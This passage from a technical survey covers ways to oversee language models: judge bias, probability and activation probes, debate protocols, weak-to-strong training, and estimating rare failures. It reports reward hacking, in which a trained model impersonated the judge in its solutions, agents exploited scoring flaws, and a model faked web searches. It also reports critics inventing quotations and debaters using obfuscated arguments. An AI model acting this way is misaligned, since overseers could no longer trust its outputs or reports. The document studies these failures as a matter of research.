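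Removing the models' names is sensible because authorship labels can sway a judge, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found. But it is not sufficient, since explicit knowledge of who wrote an answer did not explain the bias in the medical rankings. A detailed rubric does not remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted under rubrics and was stronger for answers that the judge recognised as its own. The safest choice is a judge from a different developer than any of the models it grades, because judges can also favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this preference using judges that never grade their own outputs.

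An overseer with a set of human preferences can correct several biases at once. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence after the fact to match how often humans agree with the judge, both overall and within groups such as answers from models in the judge's own family.

### The expected score

A judge that writes "4" may have been close to writing "5" or close to writing "3". If the overseer can read the log-probabilities at the position of the score, the whole distribution is available, and its average is the expected score:

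$$E = \frac{\sum_s s\,p(s)}{\sum_s p(s)}$$

The sums run over the allowed scores, and the division discards any probability on other tokens. Suppose a judge rates two answers on a scale of 1 to 5:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Probability of 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Probability of 5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Likeliest score | 4 | 4 |
| Expected score | 4.45 | 3.55 |

At a temperature of zero the judge writes "4" for both, and the overseer sees a tie. The expected scores are 0.9 apart.

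An overseer without log-probabilities can approximate the expected score by asking for the rating many times and averaging. Individual ratings here have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the average of $n$ ratings is typically off by $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.16 after ten ratings and 0.05 after a hundred. Five ratings of each answer are enough in this example, because the averages tie only if all ten ratings are 4, which happens 0.25% of the time. If the expected scores differed by only 0.1, even a hundred ratings of each answer would leave a typical error of 0.07 in the difference. With log-probabilities, one call per answer gives the expected score with no sampling error. Repeated ratings match the original probabilities only if they are sampled at a temperature of 1, and not every provider lets the customer set the temperature.

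Probabilities also improve the order swap. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of winning when A comes first and a 40% chance when B comes first. The two written verdicts cancel out, but the probabilities average 65% for A. *TrustJudge* combines the two orders this way and replaces written scores with probability-weighted averages. With Llama-3.1-70B, the full method reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9%, and groups of answers with inconsistent pairwise choices from 15.2% to 4.4%.

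Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much using the expected score helps a judge agree with human preferences. They tested GPT-4o and three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the expected score did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each answer separately and without reasoning first, using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known preference, from 84.0% to 88.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

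Nearly all of that gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, each of which counted as half right. On those pairs, the expected score picked the better answer 72% of the time, which adds $0.17 \times (0.72 - 0.50)$, or 3.7 of the 4.0 points. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. Log-probabilities therefore add little when an overseer only needs to catch clearly bad answers, but help much more with ranking similar ones.

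In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) looked at what other information the distribution contains. They trained a small network to combine the scores of six open-weight judges and varied what it received from each judge. They measured the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings, averaged over ten combinations of dataset and scale.

| Information from each judge | Mean rank correlation |
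|---|---|
| Likeliest score only | 0.263 |
| Expected score only | 0.310 |
| Both scores | 0.367 |
| Summaries computed from the probabilities | 0.378 |

Using the expected score as well as the most likely one raised the correlation by 0.104. Richer summaries that included measures of confidence and spread added only another 0.011, which could be chance ($p = 0.08$). An overseer who sees only text can therefore get most of the benefit by collecting repeated ratings. Across 30 combinations of judge and dataset, each of five scales from 1–3 to 1–100 performed best at least once, so several are worth trying on answers that people have already rated.

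### When the judge reasons before its verdict

A judge model that has just written three paragraphs explaining why an answer is wrong will almost certainly give the verdict "wrong", even if the decision was close at the start.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges that check claims against evidence and can call a claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as having conflicting evidence, four recent judges chose "supported" or "refuted" 21% to 48% of the time. To see whether "conflicting" had been a close second, Xu read the probabilities of the verdict tokens in 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, which wrote its reasoning before its verdict. The chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In the 57 responses where the judge had wrongly taken a side, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most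 likely tokens. The judge had already decided in its reasoning, so the verdict token's probability gave almost no information about how it had reached that decision.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found a milder form of the same effect. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise distribution on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. For pairwise ranking it fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

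One way around the problem is to ask the judge for a score immediately. In the two scoring formats, the expected score was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. But small models needed the reasoning for pairwise ranking. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without it. The study's four judges are now old, and the result may not apply to models trained to reason at length. An overseer who wants to keep the reasoning can run the judge several times and average the verdicts, since a close decision should come out differently in some runs.

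Xu also tried a follow-up question that needs only text. Xu gave the judge the same evidence in a new conversation, without the earlier verdict, and asked whether the evidence pointed both ways, requiring a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. On claims where taking a side was correct, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The judges could evidently detect the conflict when asked directly, but this does not establish that they had detected it while writing their verdicts. So a separate question about the evidence can reveal errors that the verdict's probability does not.

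### Signals in the judge's activations

An overseer who runs the judge on their own machines can also train a probe on its activations. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, compared three readings of the same judging pass. Three open-weight models solved problems from the standard mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, which is harder, and then judged whether their own solutions were correct. The three readings were the written YES or NO, the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, and a probe on activations at the position of the verdict. The table gives the AUROC for telling right solutions from wrong ones. Its last two columns show the share of all errors caught when a person reviews only the 5% of solutions that look most doubtful.

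| Judge and problem set | Written verdict | Probability of YES | Probe | Errors caught, probability | Errors caught, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 30.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20.0% | 25.4% |
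| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8.0% | 10.1% |

Using the probability of the verdict instead of the written verdict raised the AUROC by 0.20 on average, and using the probe raised it by another 0.07. The probe's advantage in the last two columns looks small on MATH partly because Llama got 49.4% of its MATH solutions wrong, so reviewing 5% of them could catch at most 10.1% of the errors, and the probe reached that maximum.

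Repeated sampling is a poor substitute for log-probabilities here. Between 68% and 96% of the YES probabilities were below 0.02 or above 0.98, so the ranking depends on small differences between nearly certain verdicts. A judge with a 99.9% chance of saying YES will say it a hundred times in a row 90% of the time, and one with a 99% chance will do so 37% of the time. Commercial interfaces' limits on log-probabilities matter much less. When Gulati and Wunder repeated the calculation with only the twenty most likely tokens, no AUROC changed by more than 0.0001, though twenty tokens would not cover every score on a 100-point scale.

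The probe learned from thousands of solutions with known answers, which an overseer may not have, while the probability of YES used none. When the researchers trained the probe on one problem set and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.27, and the probability of YES beat it in five of them. The two sets also differed in numerical precision and in the length allowed for solutions, so the change of problems may not be the only cause of the drop. The probability of YES is the better choice for an overseer without labelled examples of the task.

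Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested judges that compare two answers, using 50 open-weight models and eight sets of human preferences. The table shows how often each reading agreed with the human choice on five of the sets, and how well answer length predicts that choice.

| Preference set | Predictability from length | Written verdict | Average of both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
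| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar | 0.80 | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |
| Mean of all eight sets | 0.66 | 57.7% | 62.5% | 72.1% |

The probe helped most where length predicted the human choice best, so part of its gain may come from learning a rule about length. LLMBar includes worse answers deliberately written to look better, and always picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6% on LLMBar. The judges' activations therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the probe did no better than swapping the order of the answers, which needs only text,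 and in some cases did worse. It also gave no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

### An open-weight judge for a closed model

The probabilities and activations in this section all come from the judge. The model that wrote the answers supplies only text, so an overseer can have full access to the judge and only black-box access to that model. If the judge is a commercial model that doesn't return log-probabilities, the overseer can only read its written verdicts and needs repeated calls to estimate an expected score.

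The overseer collects the closed model's answers through the ordinary interface and runs them through an open-weight judge, along with the question, the rubric and any source text. The overseer can then get the expected score immediately. A probe takes more work because it needs a labelled sample of the closed model's answers. Since probes lost accuracy when the task changed, the overseer should retest the probe on each new kind of question.

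A model built for grading is not necessarily the best choice. Girrbach and colleagues found that specialised judges did not outperform general-purpose models, and that one specialised judge, Prometheus, could not follow the prompts needed to read scores from its probabilities.

An open-weight judge cannot replace access to the closed model's own activations. The judge's activations come from reading the finished answer, and they may indicate that the answer is wrong. But they contain no record of what the closed model computed while writing it, so they cannot show whether that model made an honest mistake or left out information it had.

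## Having models argue before a weaker judge

A judge can mark an answer down only for errors it notices. If a much stronger model wrote the answer, the judge may miss an error that it would recognise at once if someone pointed it out. An overseer can therefore ask a second strong model to look for errors and let the judge decide which model is right. Like grading, this requires only text access.

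### Debate, consultancy and critique

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game between two models. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that expedited passport service takes two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the point on which the exchange ends, rather than everything about both places.

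In consultancy, a single strong model argues for an answer, and in some versions the judge can ask it questions. Researchers use it as a baseline because the judge gets the strong model's knowledge without hearing from an opponent. Some experiments make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, which puts consultancy at a disadvantage. In open consultancy, the model defends its own answer.

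*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a format called proposer-critic debate. The proposer answers the question and defends its answer. The critic, which has no assigned side, reads the answer, agrees or disagrees with it, and gives reasons. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct.

### What the theorems promise

Suppose a model reports how many prime numbers there are below one billion, and the judge can only add numbers and test one number at a time for primality. Irving and colleagues describe how an opponent makes the claim checkable. The model must also state how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The model then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats until, after 30 halvings, only one number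 is left for the judge to test. A competent opponent can therefore expose a false total but not refute a true one.

Debate resembles an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover under rules that ensure a true claim can pass and a false one will probably fail. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes an enormous amount of time. A judge who only checks one model's answer, with no opponent, can settle questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

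The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. The paper presents the proof as an analogy. Whether debate works with real judges depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which has to be tested for each kind of question. In the paper's one experiment, debaters chose which six pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a classifier, which raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

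Unlimited computing power is an especially unrealistic assumption, because an honest debater might need it to defend the truth. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a practical amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults a human a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. For example, a human rater would read only a small, fixed number of sentences from a long legal contract.

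This result depends on competition. Classical theorems about checking a single prover require a precise mathematical definition of the task, so they fail when some steps depend on a human judgement that nobody can write as a program. Two competing provers make efficient checking possible again. The debaters must still be able to write out a complete argument that a person could check in full with enough time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that the judge needs to inspect very little of a debate transcript, even for complex questions.

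### Arguments too tangled to check

A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that nobody can find the false one. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two large primes is not prime, but no efficient method is known for finding its factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it will probably challenge a true one and lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments arose without prompting in debate experiments reported in 2020.

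*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the opponent an estimator. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if the prover gets the direction right.

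Suppose there are 100 ranges, one of which contains a factor, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each range a 1% chance of containing it. The prover will probably pick a range without a factor, where the estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw to win.

These rules make an honest prover's task harder, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every step. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stable arguments. If each subclaim has probability at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, where a small $\rho$ means a stable argument. The claim that most studies support a drug has a $\rho$ of 4 if two-thirds of them do, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. An argument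 with 20 steps that must all be right has a $\rho$ of 20.

The difference matters because the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/160,000 for the 20-step argument. A false argument loses on average whether or not it is stable, but a correct one can also lose if it is not stable enough. The paper's July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

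These theorems apply to debaters that have learned to debate well, usually through training. An outsider who asks a commercial model to criticise an answer has no guarantee that it will debate well, so the case for debate through an interface depends mostly on experiments.

### When a critic improves the verdict

Results up to 2024 were mixed. According to Elasky and colleagues, Akbir Khan and others found that year that debate helped judges who could not see the passage a question was about. Zachary Kenton and others found weak or no effects when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The benefit in Khan's study probably came partly from debaters giving judges evidence they lacked.

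Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 set, all with known solutions. In each pairing, one strong model was both proposer and critic, and a weaker model was the judge. The researchers scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of such answers it identifies. A judge that approves everything scores badly because it identifies none of the incorrect answers.

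| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain over consultancy, points of macro-F1 | Judge checked the answer, consultancy | Judge checked the answer, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
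| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the judge approved wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. It made no significant difference in the last two. Consultancy tends to make a judge more likely to agree, whereas a critic can give the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which a program fails.

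In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. These conditions did not hold in the other pairings. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking. For gpt-oss-20B, this share fell from 82% to 31% when a critic was added. A large gap in problem-solving ability was neither necessary for success nor a reliable predictor of it, since the gap was 9 points in both the first and fourth pairings.

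A single critique was enough for the successful pairings. Removing the later speeches, so that the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening position, did not measurably change their macro-F1, and the verdicts were the same in 94% to 99% of cases. On the code problems, adding a second independent consultant still performed worse than debate.

Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule, especially since both conditions held or both failed in every pairing. The gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With simpler instructions, the gain for the first Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points but remained significant.

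The successful judges also finished within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so an overseer concerned only with accuracy could have used the critic's verdict without a judge. An overseer might still want a judge because the critic may be untrustworthy, but the critics in this experiment chose their own positions and were not instructed to mislead.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one of them false, about little-known technologies such as mirror life. Across five experiments, 507 people served as judges, chosen so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after a session with a single consultant was about 50%. The improvement from debate is modest,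 because guessing between two statements would be right half the time.

Judgements made with high confidence after the debate were more often right. Participants who read debates, with or without a later group discussion, were right in 61.3% of their judgements. When their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75.0% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. An overseer could act on the confident judgements and send the rest to an expert.

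Model judges gave less consistent results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (possibly by chance), and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. None of the three open-weight judges improved significantly. The strong judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debaters had little to add. Gemma's fall is more worrying, because debate is supposed to help judges that weak.

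### Claims a person can check by asking questions

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* what a person can establish by questioning one model, with no opponent. In their method, the person checks the model's claim against evidence that the model cannot alter, without trying to discover how it reached its answer. They call this verifiability without transparency.

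The main example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement, for example that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails. If there are $J$ requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a correct check in each round finds it with a probability of at least $1/J$, whatever the model replies.

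To decide when to accept, the organiser needs two figures. Let $q$ be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and $c$ the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. Assuming that every botched check passes, a false claim gets through one round with a probability of at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q)$$

A false claim gets through $n$ rounds with a probability of at most $\bar{q}^{\,n}$, even if the model adapts its replies to the earlier questions. The organiser accepts a claim once this bound falls to a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%. A true claim must get through the same rounds, so if the model gives an adequate reply with a probability of at least $a$ each time, the organiser accepts a true claim with a probability of at least $(ac)^n$.

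The outcome then depends on how well each check exposes errors. A quick random test of the product of two large tables of numbers catches a wrong result at least half the time. If the person is as reliable as Zhang and colleagues assume, five such tests keep the chance of accepting a wrong product below 3.3% and accept a right one at least 91% of the time. Redoing the whole multiplication by hand would leave a risk of up to 6.2%, because a long calculation gives the person more chances to make a mistake.

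The schedule is much harder to check. With 100 requirements and a person who is right 90% of the time, each pass is such weak evidence that the organiser needs 332 in a row to reach the 5% limit. Even if the model always replied adequately, a sound schedule's guaranteed chance of passing would be only $0.9^{332}$, which is practically zero.

The method requires a claim that is definitely true or false and doesn't change during the review. It also requires checks with a known chance of exposing an error, and a justified estimate of the person's reliability at every stage. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input, so an auditor cannot use the method to certify that a model will never do something.

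The paper's simulations used only models, with no people taking part. One model questioned another freely, without the random checks that the theorems require. On the hardest GPQA science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the answers Haiku accepted without revision, 93.5% were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of cases, or 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model.

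Haiku's acceptance was much less informative on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and 25% of the right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when questioning GPT-5.5, accepting 37% of wrong answers and 74% of right ones. Questioning can therefore stop working when the subject is too hard for the questioner, and the transcript may not show that this has happened.

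### Methods that change the model

A developer can also reward a model for winning debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that solved mathematics problems, as described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions, and its verdicts were the main source of reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

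The model learned to fool the judge when it trained without a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. When the same model also trained as a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

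The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, and the researchers had to cap critiques at between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. A rebuttal from the first model helped in that case, although rebuttals had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' debates, which involved no training. An outsider can use prompts to add the word limit and the rebuttal but can't reproduce the training.

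Weak-to-strong generalisation, which Collin Burns and others introduced in 2023, has no debate. A weak model labels a set of examples, mistakes included, and the developer fine-tunes a stronger model on those labels. The hope is that the stronger model will learn the task the labels point to without copying all the errors. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

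The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

A fine-tuning interface that accepts labelled examples is enough for the basic method. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reports that the effect grows when the training loss includes an extra term favouring the strong model's own predictions. Adding that term requires a custom loss function.

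The highest recent score comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. That result is specific to one small testbed. Anthropic reports that the agents exploited flaws in the scoring in ways it had not anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production.

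Testing a model on a different kind of data than it was trained on can hurt its performance more than training it on weak labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained models to predict people's preferences on one dataset and tested them on others. With the basic weak-to-strong method, they scored 6.4 points lower than models trained on correct labels from the new dataset. The weak labels accounted for only 1.2 points of this gap, and the other 5.2 would have remained even if every original label had been correct. *Trust Functions* (2026) addresses the weak labels by learning which ones to trust.

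Internal coherence maximisation does without a teacher. As *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes it, the algorithm searches for a set of labels that the model itself finds consistent. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, written $D_{-i}$. The second term counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two conflicting answers correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search begins with a few random labels. At each step it labels another example, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the change only if the score rises. The developer can then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. The search needs log-probabilities, so the procedure requires grey-box access.

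Fine-tuning is not always necessary. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) put the labels into the prompt as worked examples. On survey questions about the opinions of people in different countries, this gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for examples with the true labels. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did worse. There was no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and there was a loss for Brazil.

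Coherent answers also aren't necessarily true, because a model can be just as consistent about some other feature of the text. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) built datasets in which another feature stood out more than truth did, and every method it tested performed worse on them. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but did not solve the problem. An overseer without correct labels might never notice the failure.

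None of these experiments compares debate with weak-to-strong generalisation or coherence maximisation on the same task. The published scores are not comparable either, although Kenton and colleagues and Anthropic both report a "performance gap recovered". Kenton and colleagues recovered 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training on correct answers, whereas Anthropic's gap starts from the accuracy of the weak teacher.

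### Running a debate through an interface

An outsider with text access can use a critic to accept or reject an answer, or to choose among several answers to the same question. The smallest setup that Elasky and colleagues support takes three calls, one each for the answer, the critique and the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe a similar use of trained debaters, in which the user trusts the first model's answer unless the second points out a flaw.

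Before relying on the verdicts, the outsider should test both conditions on answers already marked right or wrong. If the critic can't sort these answers better than the judge can alone, its critiques add little. If it can, but the judge's verdicts don't improve, the judge is probably summarising the critiques without checking them, and a different judge or prompt may help. The critic can come from another developer, though the polls of models described earlier suggest that this removes only a small part of the models' shared errors.

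The outsider cannot use the verdicts to reward or penalise the model. If the provider allows fine-tuning, the outsider can train the model on accepted answers, but this teaches it to imitate those answers rather than to win debates against a critic that is also learning. Without fine-tuning, rejecting an answer does not change the model. It may make the same mistake on the next question, so the outsider needs a critique and a verdict every time.

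## Measuring failure rates and model identity from samples

Voting, grading and debate are all ways to judge one answer at a time. Someone deciding whether to approve a model also needs to know how often it fails, and whether customers will get the same model that passed the tests. An auditor can estimate both from samples of text, but each estimate depends on assumptions that the auditor cannot confirm from the samples alone.

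### How many clean answers are enough

Suppose an auditor sends a model $n$ prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, a clean run has probability $(1-p)^n$. The auditor wants the highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean answers, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, or 1 in 630.

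*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a sample of 100,000 conversations, in which a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

These bounds are weak for a popular service. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100,000 failures a day, and a rate of 1 in a million still means 100. An auditor would need 3 million answers without a failure to establish the lower rate. At one cent per query, that would cost $30,000, not including the cost of checking the answers.

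### What can make the bound wrong

The bound describes the prompts in the test, so it applies to customers only if the auditor samples prompts as they occur in real use. Small differences in wording can greatly change the failure rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used another model to rewrite harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewrite.

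Developers can take prompts from their own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers cut real conversations off after a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

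The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, including the tools, so a larger sample would not have corrected them.

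Outsiders rarely have access to private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' tests, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If 100,000 conversations contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 33,000, but allowing for an error that large raises it to about 1 in 3,000. Even the higher bound is too low for agents, because errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to tools and long tasks.

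Answers are not independent when an auditor reuses prompts. Suppose the 3,000 answers come from 300 prompts, each sampled ten times. If each prompt either always or never causes a failure, its ten answers count as one and the bound is only 1 in 100. Sampling each prompt once avoids this, but it reveals little about any particular prompt. When Angell and colleagues always took Llama-3.1-8B's most likely next token, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of their 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Attackers also break independence after release, because they can repeat and share any prompt that works.

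The auditor also needs a reliable way to detect failures. If a judge catches only a share $s$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$, so missing half of them doubles the bound. If the judge cannot recognise a type of failure, a run with no flagged answers provides no bound on how often it occurs. False alarms also matter when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags an average of one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 10,000. Angell and colleagues' judge probably raised false alarms less often than that, since it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. Still, an auditor should have people check the flagged answers before reporting a very low failure rate.

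### Estimating failures too rare to see

With log-probabilities, an auditor can calculate the chance of a particular output without sampling until it appears. For example, a harmful sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 given the words before it, has a probability of $0.5^{20}$, or about 1 in a million. This requires an interface that returns a probability for every token of a text the auditor chooses. An interface that lists only the twenty most likely tokens at each position may omit some of the tokens in that text. The result also covers only that exact wording, so the chance of any harmful answer may be much higher.

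Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict the worst result in a large set of prompts from a small one. They wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted output. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they assume that

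$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

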